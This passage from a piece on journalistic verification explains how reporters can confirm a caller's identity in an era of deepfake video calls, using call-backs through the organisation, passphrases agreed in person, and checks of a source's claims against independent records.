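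Cardin was suspicious because he knew the real person and could compare the caller with them. A reporter who has never met the source can use the company's method and call back through the organisation where the source claims to work. A former colleague whom the reporter finds independently may also be able to confirm a detail from the conversation. Asking the caller to turn sideways or wave a hand in front of their face, as police suggested after the Arup fraud, tests only whether the software can handle those movements.

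A reporter can't confirm a whistleblower's identity by calling the employer, because the call could reveal who has been talking. The reporter and the source may be able to meet in person, and they can then agree on a question for future calls, with an answer that neither of them puts in writing. Or the source may supply documents that the reporter can check elsewhere. If a caller who claims to be a safety inspector says that a factory failed three tests, and the regulator's files record the same three failures, the story no longer depends on the caller being an inspector. If no such record exists, the reporter has only an unidentified person's word and shouldn't publish it as an insider's account.
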